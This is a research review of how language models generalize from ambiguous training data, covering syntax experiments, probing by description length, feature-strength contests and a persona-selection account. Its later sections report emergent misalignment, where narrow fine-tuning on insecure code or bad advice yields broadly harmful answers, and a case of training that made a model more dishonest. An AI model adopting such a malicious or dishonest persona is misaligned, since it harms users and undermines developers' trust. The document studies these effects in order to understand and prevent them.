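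The researchers concluded that a learner trained only on words probably needs a stronger built-in preference than these networks have. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the transcripts may instead contain too few center-embedded sentences to lead a network to the hierarchical rule, because five-word sentences leave little room for a clause modifying the subject. Adding center-embedded sentences to the transcripts and retraining the same models would test this.

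Children also see what people are talking about. A picture for "a cat with glasses walks" shows that the cat, not the glasses, is walking. In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) trained caption-writing models on subject-verb agreement and compared them with models given white noise instead of pictures.

Pictures helped early in training when they were simple drawings of colored shapes. After 100 steps, one model scored 90.6 with pictures and 33.2 without, on a scale where chance is 50. By 500 steps, both versions scored close to 100. With natural photographs and captions, the same model scored 52.8 with pictures and 52.4 without after 1,000 steps, and 81.9 with pictures and 82.8 without after 10,000. Ten different image-processing components gave broadly similar results.

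In these comparisons, 1% of the captions were counterexamples. Without any counterexamples, the models trained on natural captions did not come to prefer the hierarchical rule, so the pictures did not make up for their absence. One reason may be that ordinary captions often describe things the picture doesn't show. For example, one caption is about boys in general, but the photograph shows a single boy. Kuribayashi and Baldwin used only two seeds per setting, so the small differences between versions are not very informative. A model whose text component had been pretrained on ordinary text scored 95.6 on natural captions after 1,000 steps, far above any of the others.

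### Large amounts of ordinary text

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, studied what pretraining contributes. They used four transformers pretrained to restore damaged text: T5 and BART, which were pretrained on English, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. They fine-tuned these models on forming questions and passive sentences, with 100,000 examples for each task. About half of the examples were sentences to copy, and the rest were questions or passives that fit more than one rule. They also trained small networks from random weights on the same data. Finally, they randomized the pretrained models' weights to erase what the models had learned, then trained them again for up to 500 passes through the data.

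The table gives the English results on counterexamples. A score is the share of sentences in which the model moved the correct auxiliary or noun to the front. The figures for randomized models are the highest they reached at any point, so they favor those models.

| Model | Questions | Passives | Questions, randomized (best) | Passives, randomized (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
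| mT5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| BART | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| mBART | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Small LSTM | 0.11 | 0.05 | | |
| Small transformer | 0.07 | 0.04 | | |

The pretrained models' preference came mainly from their pretraining text, since the same architectures did much worse without it. The randomly initialized models didn't follow the linear rule consistently either, which Mueller and colleagues think may be because they had so many parameters for so little data. Not every pretrained model developed a steady preference during fine-tuning. For example, mBART averaged 59% on English questions but exceeded 90% at some points.

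Pretraining text might contain counterexamples to the linear rule. The researchers searched 5 million English documents from mT5's training text, about 118 million sentences, for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fit the linear rule. They then multiplied the frequency of such pairs by the frequency of relative clauses on subjects, assuming the two occur independently, and estimated that mT5 had seen about two counterexamples among 3.8 billion English sentences.

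In the same sample, 526,944 sentences, about one in 225, had an auxiliary and a relative clause on the subject. These resemble the statements that led Qin and colleagues' models to the hierarchical rule, but their share is less than half the 1% at which those models learned the linear rule. A share measured in a small artificial dataset evidently doesn't carry over to web text. Web text has far more varied sentences and many other constructions that depend on phrases, and either could account for the difference.

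In *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) pretrained their own transformers on corpora that included Wikipedia and CHILDES, then fine-tuned them on questions. Qin and colleagues summarize the finding as hierarchical generalization after exposure to large amounts of natural text. This seems to conflict with *How poor is the stimulus?*, where pretraining transformers on CHILDES made them less hierarchical, so the source of the text can't be the whole explanation. *How poor is the stimulus?* makes a similar point about *Coloring the Blank Slate*, which used a different architecture, training task and evaluation as well as different data.

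Evidence for the hierarchical rule may also come from another language. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained a small language model first on English, German, Russian or Japanese text, and then on English text with the sentences that support hierarchical agreement removed. Such sentences made up half of the first-stage text in one version and none of it in the other. The researchers then tested English agreement on pairs of sentences, where chance accuracy is 50%.

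The supporting sentences raised the score from 56.0% to 61.5% when the first language was also English. They raised it by 1.7 points when the first language was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese. The researchers then gave every word a new code in the second stage, so the two stages shared no vocabulary even when both were in English. The gain for English fell from 5.5 points to 0.8, but it was 5.8 when the stages shared only 1,000 word pieces. The model apparently stored the rule in a form that depended on particular words.

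The test used three seeds. Yamaguchi and colleagues froze most of the network during the second stage, which probably limited how much it could learn. In a smaller benchmark of naturally occurring sentences, only the English gain held up. By contrast, after Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 only on English questions, it also moved the main auxiliary to the front of German questions, though it usually left a copy in the old place. mT5 had read both languages in pretraining.

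### When neither data nor design settles the outcome

The mix of training examples can explain how one design learns either rule, which the design alone can't explain. But models trained on the same data can also generalize differently. McCoy and colleagues' original question data included center-embedded statements to copy, and most of their recurrent networks still followed the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues also got different results from the same English question data when they changed the training objective. Center-embedded sentences encourage the hierarchical rule only in a learner whose architecture and objective let it use them.

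Neither account explains why runs with identical data and design can end with opposite rules. In Qin and colleagues' question experiments, every run with stable accuracy ended at 0% or 100% on the counterexamples. When right-branching sentences made up 10% of the copied statements, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%, while other runs never settled. Accuracy on ambiguous examples stayed perfect throughout, so a developer who checked only those would not have seen these differences.

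Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 models per setting on the same task for twice as many steps. When center-embedded sentences reached 10% of the copied statements, average accuracy on the counterexamples jumped from near zero to about 80%, but individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. The same two groups appeared when 90% of the statements were center-embedded, and even when all of them were. The researchers suspect that their sentences weren't varied enough for every model to learn the hierarchical rule.

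Depth also changed the pattern. With 90% center-embedded statements, three-layer models clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. Zhao and colleagues infer that the smaller models lacked the capacity to apply either rule consistently. The larger models were more consistent from sentence to sentence, but which rule they applied still depended on the seed.

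Model size had a different effect in pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues took two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice questions, some of the 80 runs of the smaller model learned to give valid answers and others scored near zero. All runs of the larger model learned the format. Unlike the question-formation runs, which differed in which of two rules they applied, these runs differed in whether they had acquired a skill.

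If two runs differ only in their seeds and learn opposite rules, the mix of sentences can't be what separated them, and neither can the architecture. Data and design can still change the proportion of runs that learn each rule, and measuring that proportion takes many runs. Suppose that a setting produces the hierarchical rule 80% of the time. The standard error of a proportion *p* estimated from *n* runs is

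$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 18 percentage points for 5 runs and about 4 for 80. There is also a one-in-three chance that all 5 runs learn the hierarchical rule, which would make the setting look fully reliable. Ahuja and colleagues, and DuSell and Cotterell, averaged five runs per setting in their comparisons of objectives and architectures. With so few runs, an experimenter can detect a change from almost never to almost always, but can't reliably tell a design that learns the intended rule 60% of the time from one that learns it 90% of the time.

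## The view that the easiest feature to detect wins

A pretrained language model can detect many features of a text before fine-tuning, such as whether a review is positive or how long it is. Another view is that fine-tuning mostly selects among these features, and that when several fit the training labels equally well, the model follows the one it can detect most easily. If so, a developer could predict which rule the model will learn by measuring beforehand how easily it detects each feature.

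This view began with a puzzling error by BERT, an early pretrained language model. McCoy and others reported in 2019 that BERT, after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, took "the lawyer followed the judge" to imply "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two contain the same words. This shortcut gave the right label for about 90% of the training examples with this kind of overlap and the wrong label for the rest. BERT also represented who did what to whom, which other researchers could extract from its representations with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues tried to explain why a model would prefer the less reliable of two features when it represents both.

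### Measuring how easy a feature is to detect

Researchers usually check whether a model represents a feature by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the feature from the model's internal representations. High probe accuracy doesn't mean that a feature is easy to find, because a large probe can memorize arbitrary tags. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on ELMo, another early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They also trained probes to predict a random tag assigned to each word in the vocabulary. On the model's lowest layer, the probe for random tags was 96.3% accurate, compared with 93.7% for the part-of-speech probe.

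Their alternative is minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. If a probe gives probability *q* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *q* bits. This is 1 bit when the probe gives each of two labels 50%, 0.01 bits when it gives the correct label 99%, and 6.6 bits when it gives the correct label only 1%.

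At the start there is no trained probe, so Alice sends a first small block of labels at full cost, log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

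where *t*ᵢ is the number of labels Bob has after block *i*, *S* is the number of blocks, and *p* with subscript θᵢ is the probe after training on those labels.

Here is a made-up case with 16 yes/no labels, which would take 16 bits to encode without a probe. The probabilities are those the probe gives to each correct label in the block.

| Block | Easy feature: probability | Easy feature: bits | Hard feature: probability | Hard feature: bits |
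|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 labels | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Next 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Next 4 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
| Last 8 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 3.06 | | 7.54 |

Both probes get every label right by the last block, but their code lengths differ because the probe for the hard feature needed more examples to learn it. In the ELMo experiment, the code took 173,000 bits for parts of speech and 302,000 for random tags, so this measure correctly ranked the random tags as harder.

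Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by code length. To compare an intended feature *t* with a competing feature *s*, they divide the code length of *s* by that of *t*, MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*). A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to detect. If the competing feature is the easy one in the table, the ratio is 3.06/7.54, or 0.41, and the account predicts that a model will follow the competing feature unless it sees enough counterexamples.

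### Tests on fine-tuned classifiers

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small LSTM to classify sequences of ten numbers. The competing feature was always the presence of the number 2, and the intended feature varied. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2 (a ratio of 1.26), the network made no errors on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of the training data. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match (a ratio of 0.001), the network relied on the 2 even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

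This test barely covered the range between the extremes. The other two intended features, both about repeated numbers, had ratios of 0.001 and 0.002, and the researchers noted that more features with wider variation would help. The longest codes are also inflated because probes that had seen only a few examples made confident wrong guesses. The code for matching first and last numbers was almost 400,000 bits, about twice the length needed to send 200,000 labels without a probe.

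The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the competing feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the competing one, so it is a counterexample labeled "ungrammatical". They built 20 such feature pairs from three areas of English grammar. For each pair, they started with 2,000 ambiguous examples and introduced counterexamples at seven rates, from 0% to 50%.

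They summarized each model's behavior on a pair by its average F-score, a standard accuracy measure, across all seven rates. The table shows how well three measurements predicted that average, using Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the account is right, the figure in the third column should be negative, because a longer code means the intended feature is harder to detect.

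| Model | Ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) | Intended feature's MDL alone | Competing feature's MDL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

For RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-2, the ratio predicted the outcome better than either feature alone. For T5, the difficulty of the intended feature predicted the outcome almost perfectly, while the ease of the competing feature made no difference. T5's results therefore fit the simpler idea that some rules are hard to learn better than the idea that two features compete. The LSTM could learn only 11 of the 20 tasks, and most of those required 50% counterexamples regardless of the ratio.

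Lovering and colleagues found that pretrained models learned the intended rule without any counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to detect than the competing one. The models failed to use the intended feature when it was much harder to detect, although each model could detect both features separately with at least 90% accuracy. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning may not lead a model to use a feature that pretraining left hard to detect, because the model can rely on an easier one instead.

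Voita and Titov kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the probe, but Lovering and colleagues let training adjust all the weights, so their code length measures how quickly the whole model learns to detect a feature. Fine-tuning also adjusts all the weights, so some correlation between their code length and the results of fine-tuning is unsurprising.

The measurement also requires examples in which one feature varies and the other doesn't. To measure how easy the intended feature is to detect, the researchers trained classifiers to separate counterexamples from examples with both features. A developer who has enough counterexamples to do this could add them to the training data instead.

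*What they do when in doubt* (2020) applies description length to the learner rather than to separate features. It makes two versions of an ambiguous training set by adding new inputs, labeled by one rule in the first version and by the other rule in the second. The learner prefers the rule whose version it can encode with the shorter code. This measure captures everything about the learner that affects its choice, but it doesn't explain why one rule gives a shorter code than the other.

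Correlations also don't show whether ease of detection causes the choice. Lovering and colleagues suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes the intended feature easier to detect, then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that debiasing, which is training meant to stop a model from relying on shortcuts such as overlapping words, made those shortcuts easier to read from the model's representations. If debiasing also makes models use the shortcuts less, a feature can become easier to detect while the model relies on it less. Lovering and colleagues measured ease of detection before fine-tuning, however, so their prediction could still hold.

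### Tests with reinforcement learning

Cruz and colleagues asked whether the same pattern holds when a model learns from reward. For their film-review task with GPT-2, they used proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For a prompt *x* and a continuation *y*, the reward was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{M}(x+y) & \text{if the intended feature is present}\\ -\mathcal{M}(x+y) & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

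where 𝓜 is a sentiment classifier's score for the prompt and continuation together, higher for more positive text. The researchers rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

In the prompt "4/10 review:", the low rating calls for negative text, while the word "review", the competing feature, calls for positive text. If the classifier's scores ran from −1 to 1, a positive continuation scoring 0.8 would earn a reward of −0.8, or 0.1 after rescaling to between 0 and 1. A negative continuation scoring −0.8 would earn 0.9 after the same rescaling. Low reward on such prompts therefore indicates that the model followed the competing feature.

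The researchers built six pairs of features for this task. The last column gives the smallest share of counterexamples in training that led to high reward on new counterexamples.

| Intended feature | Competing feature | MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening "-" | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating above six | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
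| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$", written after "#" if both appear | "#" | 1.33 | None |
| "$", written before "#" if both appear | "#" | 1.58 | None |
| Opening "-" | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The order matches the account's prediction. The first and last rows are the most informative because they contain the same two features with their roles exchanged. GPT-2 learned to use the opening dash without help. When the count of spaces was the intended feature, it stopped relying on the dash only once half of its training prompts were counterexamples. The gap between the second and third rows is less certain, since each ratio has a margin of about 0.05.

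A model can get high reward on counterexamples without learning the intended rule. Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts with only the intended feature, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. More counterexamples raised the reward on these prompts in the rating task but generally not in the other tasks. A model could have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases and learned no rule for this fourth kind.

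In the space-counting task, a large share of counterexamples caused a different problem, a sharp drop in reward on prompts with both features. At 50% counterexamples, prompts with both features and prompts with neither each make up 25% of the training data, so negative text is the right answer for 75% of prompts. The researchers suggest that the model learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. A developer who looked only at the counterexamples would have counted this as a success.

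A second set of experiments used a small transformer trained from scratch and the same number features as the 2021 LSTM study. The ratio for matching first and last numbers was 0.29, compared with 0.001 for the LSTM. The architecture and the range of numbers both differed, so extractability depends on the model and dataset as well as the feature.

The researchers left out runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers would discard such models too. For the larger version of GPT-2, they reused the smaller version's code lengths because they lacked the hardware to compute new ones. They also tested only one competing feature at a time, while ordinary text contains many.

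### A strength score for every feature

A study from August 2026 estimates each feature's strength from its contests with other features rather than from code lengths. The researchers chose 37 two-valued features of short passages. Some were mechanical, such as the use of all capitals or leetspeak (writing 4 for *a* and 3 for *e*). Others concerned style or content, such as whether the passage was Spanish or English, confident or hedged, accurate or false, and sycophantic or honest.

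Any two of these features form a four-cell grid. In one example, the researchers trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It sorted these by language, so language was the stronger feature. They could build grids for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each grid twice, the second time on the other two cells (English code against Spanish prose in this example), which made 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model.

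Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same topics, so the topic could not reveal a passage's class. The researchers compared fine-tuning, in which the whole model learns to answer "X" or "Y", with probes on the unchanged model. One kind of probe used the average of the representations across the passage, and another used the representation just before the model answers.

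They recorded each outcome as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives one answer over the other. For features *A* and *B*, let *d* be the average log-odds in favor of *A* across the two test cells. A positive *d* means that the classifier follows *A*. The researchers then looked for one strength score per feature such that

$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

and chose the scores that fit all the measured contests best by least squares. Chess ratings work in the same way, with one number per player and the difference between two numbers predicting the result. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction.

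The odds in favor of the stronger feature are *e* raised to the difference in scores. If one feature scores 7 and another scores 4, the odds are about 20 to 1, so the classifier would give roughly 95% probability to the answer that the stronger feature supports. A difference of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, or 73%. Many of the actual gaps were far larger. In one test of emotional tone against lying, the classifier gave log-odds of 10.4 for "emotional" on a truthful, emotional passage, and 5.6 for "not emotional" on a flat passage in which every sentence was false. The average is 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favor of sorting by tone.

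To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted the scores on the rest and predicted the missing result. Their predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Under fine-tuning, when *A* beat *B* and *B* beat *C*, *A* also beat *C* 98.4% of the time. These results suggest that the outcome depends more on properties of the individual features, as the extractability account holds, than on how two particular features interact.

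Language and leetspeak were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and an AI's references to itself were among the weakest, which is a problem for developers who train classifiers to catch these behaviors. For example, if all of a developer's examples of sycophantic replies happen to answer users who want reassurance, the classifier may learn to recognize those users instead of the sycophancy, and then miss sycophantic replies to everyone else. With the larger model Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmfulness, but they mostly remained weak.

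### Why a single number works for probes

For probes that average over a passage, a short calculation shows why one number per feature is enough. Suppose that switching feature *A* from one value to the other shifts the average representation by a vector **a**, and that feature *B* shifts it by **b**. The training classes differ in both features, so their averages differ by **a** + **b**, and a simple linear probe scores a passage along that direction. A test passage with *A*'s first value and *B*'s second lies at (**a** − **b**)/2 from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is

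$$(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\mathbf{a}\|^2-\|\mathbf{b}\|^2\right)$$

The terms that combine the two features cancel, so the score is half the difference between the squared lengths of **a** and **b**. If **a** has length 3 and **b** has length 2, the score is (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5, and the probe's prediction follows *A*. The feature that shifts the representation more wins. The researchers found that the size of this shift predicted probe strength well, even for odd features such as a random string planted in the text.

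Fine-tuning is harder to predict from the representations. Many features, especially planted words and symbols, were much stronger in fine-tuning than the size of their shifts suggests. Fine-tuning strength correlated more closely with the shift at the point where the model is about to answer (a rank correlation of 0.85) than with the shift averaged over the passage (0.63). The researchers could not find out exactly why, but they suspect that fine-tuning makes more use of attention to pick up cues that occur in only one place.

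The researchers describe feature strengths in probes and in fine-tuning as only weakly correlated. The rank correlation across all 37 features was 0.63, and the ordinary correlation for the results of individual pairs was 0.52. An earlier set of 21 features had given 0.87, but the two methods disagree most on the safety features and planted cues that the researchers added later. This weakens predictions of fine-tuning based on an ordinary probe. The code lengths of Lovering and colleagues may have predicted fine-tuning better because their probes adjusted the whole model.

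Probe rankings were almost identical in four other models, including models from other developers, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Fine-tuning rankings agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

### Where the scores fail

If a single score per feature decides which one wins, the same feature should win whichever way the two are paired in training. It usually did, with some exceptions in fine-tuning. A classifier trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The winner also changed with the pairing for sycophancy against hedging and for sycophancy against remarks in parentheses. These reversals tended to involve features whose representations were already correlated, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict them.

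When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave the same answer to nearly every passage, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature won. The random seed therefore matters most when the scores are too close to be much help in predicting the winner.

Making the losing feature more intense, for example by making every sentence of a passage an extravagant lie, moved fine-tuned classifiers toward it by an average of 3.7 in log-odds. This reversed the result in 58% of near ties but not where the gap was wide. Probes moved by only about 0.2. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also shifted fine-tuned classifiers but hardly affected probes.

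The researchers also tried adding a third cell to the training data, with labels that followed the weaker feature. In the code example, this could mean adding English code with the label "code". The added cell moved nearly every pair toward the intended feature by 10 to 20 on the log-odds scale, and the classifier then handled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. The classifier failed consistently when the strength gap was above about 12.7, mostly for behaviors such as lying. When the researchers added fewer counterexamples, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data.

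### Reward models and preference training

Classifiers that sort passages into two groups differ from the systems that developers train with human feedback, so the researchers ran several checks on their earlier set of 21 features. They trained reward models on comparisons in which the better answer also had a particular style. The reward models followed the same ranking as the classifiers, so a style that beat a competing feature in classification also dominated the reward model's scores.

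They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They scored how consistently a trained behavior followed the same feature as the classifier on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means always and 0 means no relationship. DPO scored 0.80 and ordinary fine-tuning on example answers scored 0.81. The scale is a rescaled rate, so 0.80 means that the behavior followed the classifier's feature about 90% of the time. The score was 0.83 for training models to refuse requests, 0.60 for training them to be cautious, and 0.56 for training them to make disclosures.

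These checks support using classifier results as a guide to preference training, but only for the easier cases. Most of them covered pairs that differed widely in strength, so they did not test the pairs of similar strength and the reversals, where the scores had worked poorly. In another test, with six correlated features instead of two, probe and fine-tuning results only partly agreed.

The study needs replication. A human chose all the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the work of running the experiments and often misunderstood instructions. The researchers checked that the designs and baselines made sense, ran an automated reviewer and confirmed that the code reproduced the main figures, but they did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, and give the overall story about an 80% chance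 of being right. They worry most about the AI-written passages, only some of which they read. If those passages differed in unintended ways, some of the measured strengths could belong to other features.

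## The view that pretraining supplies the candidates

A language model's pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers and fictional characters, and predicting the next word well depends partly on who is writing. On another view of fine-tuning, the model therefore already contains many personas (patterns of behavior that occur together in text), and fine-tuning mainly changes how probable each one is. If several personas fit the fine-tuning examples, the model ends up with the one that pretraining made most probable, even when some other rule would be shorter to write down. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, described a version of this view in 2026 as the persona selection model.

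### Prior times likelihood

Bayes' rule, which Ahuja and colleagues used to compare grammars, also expresses this view. Their prior favored grammars with fewer rules. Here, a candidate's prior is the probability that the pretrained model gives it before any fine-tuning. For a general candidate *G* and a narrow candidate *N*, fine-tuning data *D* change the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid N)}$$

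Suppose the training data are requests for code, each answered with insecure code. The general candidate, *G*, is a malicious character who does harm on any topic. The narrow candidate, *N*, is an assistant who writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful. Malicious characters are probably much more common in ordinary text, so suppose pretraining makes *G* ten times as probable as *N*. All the numbers in this example are invented.

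| Fine-tuning data | How often *G* and *N* would answer this way | Odds of *G* to *N* |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 to 1 |
| 100 insecure answers | 90% and 90% | 10 to 1 |
| 100 insecure answers | 90% and 95% | 1 to 22 |
| 4 helpful answers on other topics | 50% and 99% | 1 to 1.5 |

In the second row, both candidates explain the insecure code equally well, so the malicious character keeps its 91% share however much of the code is added. In the third row, a slightly better fit is enough to make the narrow candidate the more probable one. Fine-tuning sets often have thousands of examples, so if fine-tuning followed Bayes' rule exactly, the prior could determine the outcome only when candidates fit almost equally well. The last row shows the effect of counterexamples.

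The ordinary helpful assistant starts out far more probable than either candidate. But if it would leave a security hole in only 5% of its answers, and a candidate would in 90%, each insecure example multiplies the odds against it by 18. Five examples are then enough to outweigh initial odds of a million to one in its favor.

Bad data on several topics should favor the general candidate, a malicious character. If the data contain bad medical advice as well as insecure code, the narrow candidate has to be an assistant with two unrelated faults, which must be even rarer in text than an assistant with one. The malicious character explains both faults without any further assumption.

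### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

Betley and colleagues found the best-known case by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on the narrow task of completing code insecurely. The models then gave harmful answers to some prompts unrelated to code, even to a remark like "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with human values or with what the developer intended.

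The original test has eight open-ended questions. Another language model grades the answers, and the result is the percentage that are both misaligned and coherent. The coherence requirement excludes the garbled answers that models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes give. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Fine-tuning on these datasets caused more misalignment and more coherent answers than fine-tuning on the code did.

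The fine-tuned models misbehave only some of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3.1, on the bad medical advice, and 4.5% of its answers on the original test were both misaligned and coherent. They also took four models fine-tuned on insecure code and scored their answers to 2,000 prompts from a public chatbot site for evilness, from 0 to 100. These models averaged 28, while the original models averaged 50 when instructed to act evil.

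Some of the measured misalignment may have nothing to do with a malicious character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on online answers to chemistry questions, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted answers to the same questions in another. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Zhang and colleagues note that any further fine-tuning can make a model lose part of its earlier safety training. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, also reports misalignment in the small model Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on several harmless real-life datasets. After reading the answers by hand, its writers concluded that the usual test overestimates the effect because it counts kinds of response that are not really emergent.

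### Bird names and German cities

Betley and colleagues later showed that the effect also occurs with harmless data. When they fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, it began to answer questions unrelated to birds as if it lived in the 19th century. They call such cases weird generalization. The training examples fit both "use the old names for birds" and "write like a person of the 19th century." On the candidate view, the model learns the second rule because nearly everyone who used those names in the pretraining text was writing in that period.

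Another dataset contained nothing nationalist but linked numbers to places, for instance 91 to "Danzig", the German name of the Polish city Gdańsk. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) replicated the experiment on another model, Qwen3-14B, which then produced unprompted references to German nationalism and the imperial and Nazi eras.

These effects can also arise in ordinary development. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills had made it more dishonest.

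### Why the general solution comes more easily

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice on medicine alone, or it could learn to misbehave on every topic. Zhang and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared these narrow and general solutions on measures of efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach.

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues give a geometric reason, independent of characters, why a change on a few examples tends to spread. For example, a model's output might be a weighted sum of two input features, with both weights starting at zero. Fine-tuning must raise the output to 1 on the input (1, 0). Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes the smallest change that does this, which sets the weights to (1, 0). The output for a related input, (0.8, 0.6), then rises to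 0.8, although no training example required it. Keeping that output at 0 would require weights of (1, −1.33), a change 67% larger. Gradient descent doesn't make this larger change because the training data don't require it.

In a large network, the relevant overlap is between the directions the weights would have to move to change each answer. Awasthi and colleagues prove that when this overlap is large enough, an edit to a few examples must also change the model's behavior elsewhere, even if the weights change little. Pretraining sets the starting weights, so it still strongly influences which changes spread and where. However, their guarantee weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, and they tested it only on linear and simple non-linear models.

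Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate, the size of each training step, changed during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and searched for a run that had learned the training data at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on unrelated questions. The largest such difference shrank toward zero as they evaluated more answers. Models that had learned the bad advice better usually also misbehaved more broadly. This fits the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, but all the runs used the same data and objective, so they may have covered only a small part of the possible solutions.

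### Is the character there before fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning selects a character that already exists, researchers should be able to find it in the model beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated domains shared a small set of directions in a model's internal activations, which the researchers extracted before any harmful fine-tuning. When they kept the activations out of these directions during fine-tuning, broad misalignment did not develop. When they added the directions to the untouched model, it became misaligned. They also ran matched controls with random directions. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment, as expected from the two-fault example above.

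A model can also learn characters from documents. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes training a model on documents that tie several behaviors to one character. The link appeared only under later fine-tuning, when training on one of the behaviors brought out another. Because the experimenters controlled the text the model was trained on, the result is more direct evidence that earlier text determines how later fine-tuning generalizes.

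Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They fine-tuned models in 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset. For each of 822 test questions, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of the question and its average representation of the training prompts. The farther away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The relation for single questions is probably weaker, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, and the automatic judge's scores correlated only 0.6 with human ratings.

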